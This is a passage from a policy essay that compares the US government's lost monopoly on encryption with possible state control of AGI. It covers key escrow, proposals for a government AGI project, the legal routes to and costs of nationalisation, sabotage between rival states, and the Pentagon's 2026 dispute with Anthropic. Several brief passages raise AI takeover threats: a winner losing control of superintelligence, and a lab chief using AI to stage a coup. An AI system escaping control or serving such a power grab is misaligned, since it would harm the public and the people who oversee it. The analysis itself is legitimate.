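Export controls lasted longer. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. The rules were meant to keep strong ciphers away from foreign governments, but they also weakened what Americans could buy. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* explains that many manufacturers made a single product weak enough to export, rather than making a stronger version for the home market as well. For much of the 1990s the usual export limit was a 40-bit key, while the American standard that banks used had a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper would need about 65,000 times as many guesses to try every 56-bit key as to try every 40-bit key.

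The controls did not stop foreigners from making their own encryption. In 1993, a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Customs officers also could not stop software from crossing borders. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free public-key program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). He hurried because the Senate was considering language saying that the government should be able to recover the original text of encrypted messages. He said he gave PGP only to Americans, but copies soon spread around the world.

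The US Customs Service began investigating the export in 1993. Jarvis and Martin think a successful prosecution could have established that posting software online counted as exporting it, which would have restricted distribution inside the United States too. In 1996 prosecutors announced that they would not bring charges, and gave no reason.

By then President Bill Clinton's administration was trying a different approach. It accepted that people needed strong encryption but wanted to supply a kind that the government could decrypt. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones, and in February 1994 it made the chip a federal standard. As the computer scientist Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the chip would start each call by sending a copy of the call's key, encrypted with another key known to the government.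 Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two government bodies would hold the keys needed to decrypt that copy and release them to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

The government did not make the Clipper chip compulsory, so criminals could simply buy something else. AT&T redesigned a secure telephone to include the chip after officials lobbied the company, but other businesses boycotted it, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). Civil-liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys to private conversations, and Blaze and others showed that the design had a fundamental flaw. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to EFF. The FBI had recommended in 1992 that the government ban encryption it could not read, but no such law passed.

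Key escrow lasted a year or two longer than the chip. In 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys, and Vice President Al Gore offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later products. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop such products. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to support key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it. A worldwide system could hardly work without other rich countries.

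### Bernstein v. United States and the relaxation of 2000

The export rules also faced challenges in court. An engineer named Phil Karn asked to export a disk of source code from a cryptography textbook by Schneier. The book had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas, but the State Department classified the disk as a defence article. A federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's case in March 1996 and called the export a "political question".

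Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, did better in California. He had noticed that the government allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data have changed, but restricted encryption. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. After trying for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and later found the licensing rules unconstitutional. Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export list that November, but Patel rejected the new rules too.

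An appeals court upheld her judgment by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. Writing for the majority, Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She held that these defects together made the rules a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. She compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs.

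The victory did not set a lasting precedent, because in September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before it could do so, the government changed the rules again. In January 2000 it made publicly available encryption source code eligible for a licensing exemption, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and relaxed the controls on commercial products. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that the NSA itself had come to support looser export rules in the late 1990s.

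### Why the monopoly failed

Published mathematics and easy copying made a complete ban unenforceable, and free-speech law made attempting one risky. But these were not enough to bring strong encryption into everyday use. PGP was free and widely available, but so hard to use that few people did. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency would gladly have tolerated amateur programs if it could have kept every company with revenue above $10 million a year out of encryption. It expected amateurs to make mistakes it could exploit.

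Companies were therefore the most important opponents. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen participants in the key escrow dispute and concluded that industry had decided the outcome by arguing that foreign customers would reject American products if the American government could read what they encrypted. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, mostly credited the court rulings and public anger about privacy. But Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned the rulings as an important factor. The sample is small and the participants have reputations to protect, but McConnell's recollection is hard to reconcile with George's. The courts did more to protect researchers who wanted to publish than to end key escrow.

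Commercial demand also changed what counted as a threat. In the 1970s Inman knew of no buyers for encryption except governments and drug dealers, and was puzzled that academics wanted to work on it. Researchers in California told him that businesses would need it to protect their computers. In 1982 Wallerstein recognised that too much secrecy could harm national security, because foreign agents might manipulate unprotected financial data. Inman later came to much the same view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had to decide again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply ciphers to protect American companies, and cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. The damage to intelligence had also been smaller than he feared, because foreigners were slow to adopt the new methods. The state gave up its monopoly both because it was beaten and because it decided that the monopoly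 did more harm than good.

### Influence after the monopoly

The NSA kept some control over cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that after its public defeats in the 1970s, the agency turned to research funding and technical standards, where it had more power and attracted less attention.

The NSA's influence over funding was uneven. The National Science Foundation let the NSA review grant proposals but kept the right to decide. The NSA had approved the grant that helped pay for RSA because, according to its internal history, the wording was too general for reviewers to spot the threat. When Adleman applied for another grant, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. He feared it would then classify his results, and the foundation paid instead.

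The NSA gained more by shaping standards. In the 1970s it worked with IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that banks adopted. NSA officials reasoned that one influential standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave them with fewer to worry about. They pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false", but the declassified record shows that his denial was at best misleading.

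In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had continued to weaken encryption standards and commercial products, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Suspicion centred on a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency had published in 2006. The standards agency advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

These disclosures are good evidence that a government can give up a monopoly and still pursue its aims. However, influence over a standard gives it much less than a monopoly would, because it works only while users trust the standard and cannot stop anyone from choosing a different cipher. Such influence helps a state read other people's messages, which is what the NSA wanted. But a government that feared what a private company might do with AGI would gain little from a hidden weakness unless it could use the weakness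 to control or disable the system.

### Computing power and published weights

Advanced AI shares some of the conditions that ended the state's monopoly on cryptography, but how similar the two cases are depends on whether a developer has published the model's weights. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Condition | Models that need very large data centres, with secret weights | Models with published weights |
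|---|---|---|
| Published mathematics | Helps rivals, but they also need the computers | Matters less, because the finished model is available |
| Cheap copying | Absent unless somebody steals or leaks the weights | Present |
| Commercial demand | Present | Present |
| Free-speech protection | Likely for papers, but not for running a data centre | Uncertain |

The largest difference between cryptography and AGI is the resources people need to use published research. A programmer who received the RSA report could write a working cipher on an ordinary computer. Someone who reads how a company trained a frontier model still needs the chips and electricity to repeat the work. A government could therefore restrict training, as Congress restricted plutonium plants, without suppressing any papers. The restriction would weaken if better methods or cheaper chips let smaller groups train equally capable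 models.

Published model weights are closer to PGP, because once copies exist in many countries, no government can recall them, and an order to the original developer achieves little. The US government applied export controls to an AI model in June 2026, but such controls work best when the owner keeps the model on its own servers. The state would still have some control through computing power, as Bostrom argued about open code, because large models need expensive hardware to run at scale.

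Bernstein's victory may not protect people who publish model weights. The court withdrew the opinion, and Judge Myron Bright, whose vote made the majority, saw merit in the argument that source code is often not expressive, according to Internet Library. Fletcher had also relied on Bernstein's code being "text intended for human understanding", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reports. Weights are long lists of numbers that people cannot read in that way, so a court could protect a paper about a model and still allow controls on the model itself.

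Commercial demand is the condition that applies most clearly to both kinds of model. A government worried only about the most capable systems could ignore hobbyists and concentrate on a few large companies, as the NSA would have liked to do with encryption. Those companies would be easy to find, but they could also argue that foreign customers would turn to competitors if they thought the American government controlled the product, an argument that helped defeat key escrow.

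## The proposal for an American government AGI project

The US government has not tried to take over AGI development, but since 2024 an influential forecaster and a congressional advisory body have argued that the government should lead it. Both modeled their proposals on the Manhattan Project and expected private companies to do most of the building.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's, but he adds dates. He says he is mainly predicting what will happen, though he also argues that a government project is the only sane course.

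Aschenbrenner expected large technology companies to earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by 2025 or 2026, and to train models on computing clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028. Under the proposal, Congress would then have to find trillions of dollars for chips and power. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peaks, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That is roughly the yearly investment planned for Stargate, a private data-centre programme that OpenAI helps to lead. But private spending on this scale weakens the case for a state project, because AI companies have investors, whereas the physicists of 1940 needed the government to fund the plants for making an atomic bomb when nobody else would.

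The next premise is about capability. Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to automate much software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. He thought scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close, and that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into critical systems by itself, might convince the rest. He compares this with early 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to closing the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The comparison is good evidence that a slow government can suddenly move fast, but weaker evidence that it would take over AGI development, because it got its Covid vaccines by signing contracts with drug companies.

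Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, so officials would put AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons. He mostly fears China, but he also thinks the head of a private laboratory could become able to overthrow the US government. His forecast therefore rests on two of the fears that could lead a government to intervene, and a defence contract would do least to ease the fear of a company.

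His last premise, which he considers almost sufficient by itself, is that Chinese intelligence could steal a company's methods and finished models. He doubts that any company could stop a determined effort without vetted staff, constant monitoring and guarded buildings that only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders can hardly check this, since neither the spies nor their victims have much reason to publish proof. Even if it is true, it is a better reason for the government to help guard the laboratories than to take control of them. The government already helps to guard companies that build secret aircraft and leaves their owners in charge.

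Aschenbrenner imagines the laboratories, the cloud-computing companies and the government forming a joint venture, rather than the government putting every researcher on the military payroll. The laboratories would agree to merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies' relationship with the government might resemble Boeing's with the Pentagon, and they could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He points out that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

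This flexibility makes the forecast more plausible but less informative. A large defence contract, a forced merger and a seizure could all count as "The Project", but each would leave different people in charge. Aschenbrenner says much more about why officials would want control than about how they would get it. He defends Bostrom's premises about belief and motive in detail but mostly assumes the one about capacity.

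*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner's forecast makes the dangerous race it describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival. This is hard to test because officials might have reached the same view without him, but the idea did spread quickly from San Francisco to Washington.

### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The report, which the Commission condensed in *2024 Executive Summary*, made 32 recommendations. In the first, the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive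 domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

The details were less drastic than the name suggested. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's orders the highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill them before others. Neither measure required a company to give up its shares or stop its own research. Groves had used much the same method with DuPont, except that he was paying for factories that no company would have built for itself.

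The recommendation shows that by 2024 an official body saw AGI as a threat to the government's power. It is weak evidence of what the government would do, because the Commission can only advise. Two years later, Congress had not created the programme.

### What the Genesis Mission does

The closest thing to such a project is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that officials have also compared with the Manhattan Project. President Donald Trump created it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The order describes a race for global dominance in AI, but its instructions are narrower. In extracts collected by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, it directs the department to build a platform that combines federal scientific data with powerful computers. Researchers would use the platform to train models for scientific work and to run AI agents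 that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, complained that people talked about it as though AI were the goal. He said it is "AI for something", meaning science and engineering, in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

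The mission also depends on the companies that a state AGI project would replace or absorb. According to the Department of Energy fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*, its agents run on the best reasoning models from American industry, though the department also tunes such models for its own purposes and develops specialised ones. Officials showed a recorded demonstration of the mission's platform in July 2026. One of the platform's main attractions was that a scientist could choose a company's model and start work without waiting for a purchase order. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* also reports that the department announced 278 research awards at the event, the largest of which was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy.

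By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" had been the government's official term for AI in general since September, so the title doesn't necessarily mean that the state is building superintelligence. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged $2.4 billion in software and computing credits by early October.

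Money was the main constraint in late November 2026. "We are limited by funding", Gil said. About 15 federal agencies had together committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, but Congress had not passed a budget for the new fiscal year. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. By comparison, the $500 million that Roosevelt authorised for the atomic bomb in 1942 would be about $7–11 billion today.

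For now, the Genesis Mission makes the government a bigger customer of AI companies. It does not give the government ownership of these companies or control over their research, and it does not restrict what their competitors can train. It could still help a government that later wanted more control, because it is giving federal laboratories experience with frontier models and large AI computers.

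### What a takeover would need in law

The Supreme Court established in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that an American president cannot seize a company simply by declaring that national security requires it. During the Korean War, a strike threatened to stop steel production, and in April 1952 President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. Truman claimed the power to do this as president and commander-in-chief, without relying on any law that allowed the seizure.

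The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during labour disputes. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel seizure case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Congress has passed no law for taking over AI companies, so a president who seized one by decree would have a weak legal case. Truman lost even though the country was at war and the armed forces needed steel.

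Emergency powers offer some ways round this, but they also come from Congress. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring an emergency activates only powers that other laws already grant. A surviving part of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces, but it covers articles and materials, and a court might not extend it to a research laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests a less direct method, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. If the courts accepted such a broad reading of the act, this could create something close to a state monopoly without nationalising any company.

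The safest route is therefore a new law. Congress created the atomic monopoly this way, and President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before. But a new law would take time and give the companies a chance to lobby. In a fast takeoff, a president might act first and leave the courts to rule later. Truman held the mills for almost eight weeks before he lost in court. In Bostrom's example, that would be more than half the time between the crossover and strong superintelligence.

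Even with a valid law, the government would have to pay for what it took, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means the market price. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that forcing AI companies to hand over half their stock would probably break this rule. Regulation is cheaper because courts often require no payment when a rule reduces the value of a business but leaves the owners able to run it. The Constitution therefore gives the government a financial reason to prefer soft nationalisation.

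### What the companies would cost

Comparing the companies' prices with federal spending gives a rough idea of whether the government could afford them. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). By then, OpenAI's plan to go public had prompted talk of a trillion-dollar valuation, so a price between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion is a reasonable assumption for late 2026. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year.

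| | If OpenAI costs $1 trillion | If OpenAI costs $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both companies | $1.97 trillion | $2.47 trillion |
| Share of one year's federal spending | 28 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Yearly interest, if the government borrows the money at 4.5 per cent | $88 billion | $111 billion |

The purchase would cost as much as the federal government spends in 15 to 18 weeks. This is a huge sum, but the government would pay it only once and then own two valuable companies. The interest would be close to what the Manhattan or Apollo project would cost in its most expensive year at today's scale.

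The actual cost would be higher. Shareholders usually get more than the market price in a takeover. A 30 per cent premium would raise the total to between $2.6 trillion and $3.2 trillion. The government would also have to replace the private investment that pays for new data centres. Even then, it would own only two of the leading developers. Google's AI laboratory belongs to a company worth several trillion dollars, and the government would have to separate the laboratory from that company, buy the whole company or forbid it to train frontier models.

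The price could also fall sharply if investors lost faith in the companies. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes nationalisation in that case. A government that bought them for this reason would be rescuing a failing industry, so the purchase would be little evidence that it felt threatened. A threat of seizure might also drive the price down, though courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself.

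The government could fund an AGI project if Congress were frightened enough. Congress was nowhere near that frightened in November 2026, when it was still arguing over a few hundred million dollars for Genesis.

### Contracts instead of ownership

Historical examples support Carrigan's objection that a state can often get what it wants by contract. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* cites electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Every modern army depends on them, yet the American government buys them from private suppliers and is often not the largest customer.

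Those who expect a state project reply that none of these technologies could defeat an army by itself. If superintelligence is more like a bomb than like electricity, the state has a reason to control the technology itself and not just some of its uses. But Aschenbrenner, who makes this comparison, also expects the government to work with AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing, so much of the disagreement is about how strict the contracts would be.

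Contracts work as long as the company accepts the government's terms and the government trusts the company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed that a supplier can refuse those terms. A contract is least useful against a company powerful enough to ignore it, because the government would be relying on the courts to restrain a company that had grown too strong for it.

### A laboratory without its staff

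The government might also be unable to run a laboratory well after taking it over. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point in June 2026, after the government restricted access to one of Anthropic's models. In *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he lists constraints on officials, who need the main companies to stay in business, want the companies' share sales to go reasonably well, and have to keep ahead of China while freely available models improve. He adds that the government "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively", but gives no argument for this. He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, as he discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

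In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, writes that no reliable recipe exists for making a leading model. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers, who often cannot explain why one training run worked and another did not. These researchers can easily leave, because California does not enforce agreements that forbid them to join a competitor, and many are already rich enough to quit over a matter of principle.

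The essay describes one way coercion could go wrong. The government first demands an existing model on its own terms, then the newest one, and then a version without the refusals the company trained into it. The company eventually complies, but people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers leave. Investors notice the political risk, so the company struggles to raise the money for computers it has already ordered. The government guarantees its debts in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which slows research further because staff without clearances can no longer talk freely to those who have them. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

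This is a thought experiment by someone with inside knowledge, and each step could go differently. It assumes that researchers have somewhere better to go, which is true if the government takes over one company and less true if it restricts every company. It also assumes that they resent the takeover. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler, and AI researchers might stay if the takeover followed an attack or a serious accident. Some of their bosses might not object. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to destinyland's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, a post on the technology site Slashdot.

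Hiring replacements would be difficult. Lockwood, in notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, mocks the idea that a public laboratory could find affordable staff motivated by the mission, given what Meta and OpenAI pay. A government could pay the same salaries if Congress allowed it, but some civil service researchers would then earn many times more than the president.

A stronger reply is that the government might not need the staff for long. If AI systems do the research, whoever holds the models and the computers can continue without most of the staff. Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to companies in a footnote, warning that a chief executive attempting a coup would not need the employees' cooperation because AI would already have replaced most of them.

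The reply depends on timing. Until automated research works well, a hostile takeover could drive away the people needed to make it work. Once it does work, the government could run the project without them, but so could the company, which by then may be too powerful to seize. Officials would also have to trust the judgement of AI systems whose builders had left. Aschenbrenner's plan avoids this problem by starting early, so it has to bring a few hundred researchers along.

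### Sabotage by rivals

Other states might not allow the project to finish, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. If China believed that an American project was about to give the United States lasting dominance, it would have a strong reason to stop it. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and end with physical attacks on data centres or power stations. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be destabilising because it assumes that rivals would accept defeat.

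An AGI project would be harder to hide and protect than the Manhattan Project was. Germany did not know how far it had got and could not have bombed the plants in Tennessee and Washington state. A large AI data centre shows up on satellite images, draws as much power as a city and depends on software that an enemy can attack from abroad.

The threat to attack a rival's AGI project may still be less reliable than the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell whether a rival's training run will produce a better chatbot or a decisive strategic advantage. Attacking too early risks a war over nothing, but waiting may leave the attack too late. Damage to a data centre also leaves the researchers and any copies of the AI system intact.

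Aschenbrenner also expects sabotage, and he treats it as a reason for the state to take charge, because he thinks only a government can defend data centres against a foreign power. The two positions differ on what would provoke sabotage. Private companies with a large enough lead would also alarm China, but a government project would probably do so sooner, since officials in Beijing could no longer assume that the work was commercial.

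### Whether racing defeats its own aim

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons not to start one, because the race would endanger the security and form of government that the United States would be trying to protect. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that was losing the race might go to war to avoid defeat. Both sides would also have less time to make their systems safe, so the winner might lose control of what it had built. If the winner kept control, a small group of people would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

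They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, winning an unopposed race at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. If winning an unopposed race is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 4*p* + 1, which is always more than 4*p*, so the country should race even if it is certain that its rival will not.

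The argument therefore depends on whether leaders believe that winning would be worse than mutual restraint. Leaders who expect to control a superintelligence safely will not believe this. Those who do believe it still need to raise *p* by finding a way to check what the other side is doing. The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither government would take the first risk, even though inspectors at that time would only have had to look for large factories and uranium. A national project could make checking harder by hiding the leading research behind military secrecy. It could also help, because a government that controlled all the advanced work in its country could keep a promise to stop it.

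### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compare having a single project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider three issues and find a clear answer on only one.

A single American project could either ease or intensify the race to build AGI. It would not have to worry about American competitors, so it could slow down for safety, but merging the companies' computers might frighten China into racing harder. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer places to guard and could expect more help from the government, but it would be a more attractive target, and the government could help several companies with their security too.

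The effect of centralising on the concentration of power is clearer. Several developers can check one another, because customers, staff and officials can go elsewhere if one behaves badly. A single project would have no such competitor, and whoever controlled it might use it against domestic opponents. Bullock and colleagues fear this despotic outcome from too strong a state. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would be harmful for this reason, though they are unsure, and they would rather people worked on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several.

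Their answer is about what a government should do, but governments sometimes do things that are bad for the public. The risk that worries them most could even attract a leader who expected to be in charge of the project. Aschenbrenner would rely on the courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain such a leader, and he suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials. But until 1945, most members of Congress did not know that the Manhattan Project existed.

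## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The government threatened to force Anthropic to accept its terms. When the company still refused, the government punished it by excluding it from military work and ordering every federal agency to stop using its products, but did not try to take over its research.

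### From contract talks to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed military users to do some things it forbade the public to do, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

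In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft wording from December until early March.

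Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

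In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed the importance of using AI to defend democracies but refused Hegseth's terms. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

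Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury ended all use of Claude, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons told Anthropic to stop work. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, so accounts of the dispute give different dates. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

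### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War, mainly lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It protects the supplier from lawsuits over the delays this causes. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The government can demand information from industry too, and President Joe Biden used that power in 2023 to order developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests.

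The act would have given Hegseth a better legal position than Truman had when he seized the steel mills, because Hegseth would have been acting under a law passed by Congress. The act most clearly covers orders for something a company already sells. Hegseth could probably have required Anthropic to serve the Pentagon first if computing power was short. But Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude, so such an order would not have settled the dispute.

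Making Anthropic drop its terms of use would have been harder. The main regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms, since they had been in place throughout its work for the Pentagon. The government could have replied that the phrase covers terms like price and payment, not how the buyer uses the product. It could also have tried to rewrite the regulations.

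The government would have had an even weaker legal case for ordering Anthropic to change the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its limits through safeguards built into Claude as well as through contracts. If so, deleting a clause from the contract might not have made Claude perform every task the Pentagon wanted, and Anthropic might have had to train a new version. The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The government could have replied that the act covers anyone capable of filling an order, and that Trump used it in 2020 to require General Motors to make ventilators. But General Motors had already begun preparing to make them. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing it to retrain Claude would violate its freedom of speech. The law on AI models is so unsettled that it is hard to judge whether that argument would have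 succeeded. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide these questions.

### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems, even when they would come through another contractor. For example, a company building a targeting system for the army could not put Claude in it, but its accountants could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also had to certify that they did not use Claude in military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

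Hegseth relied on two laws, which define the risk differently.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
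| Where Anthropic challenged the designation | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a global computer industry exposed the Pentagon to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*. Earlier uses of the law against foreign suppliers are hard to check because it lets the Pentagon withhold its reasons.

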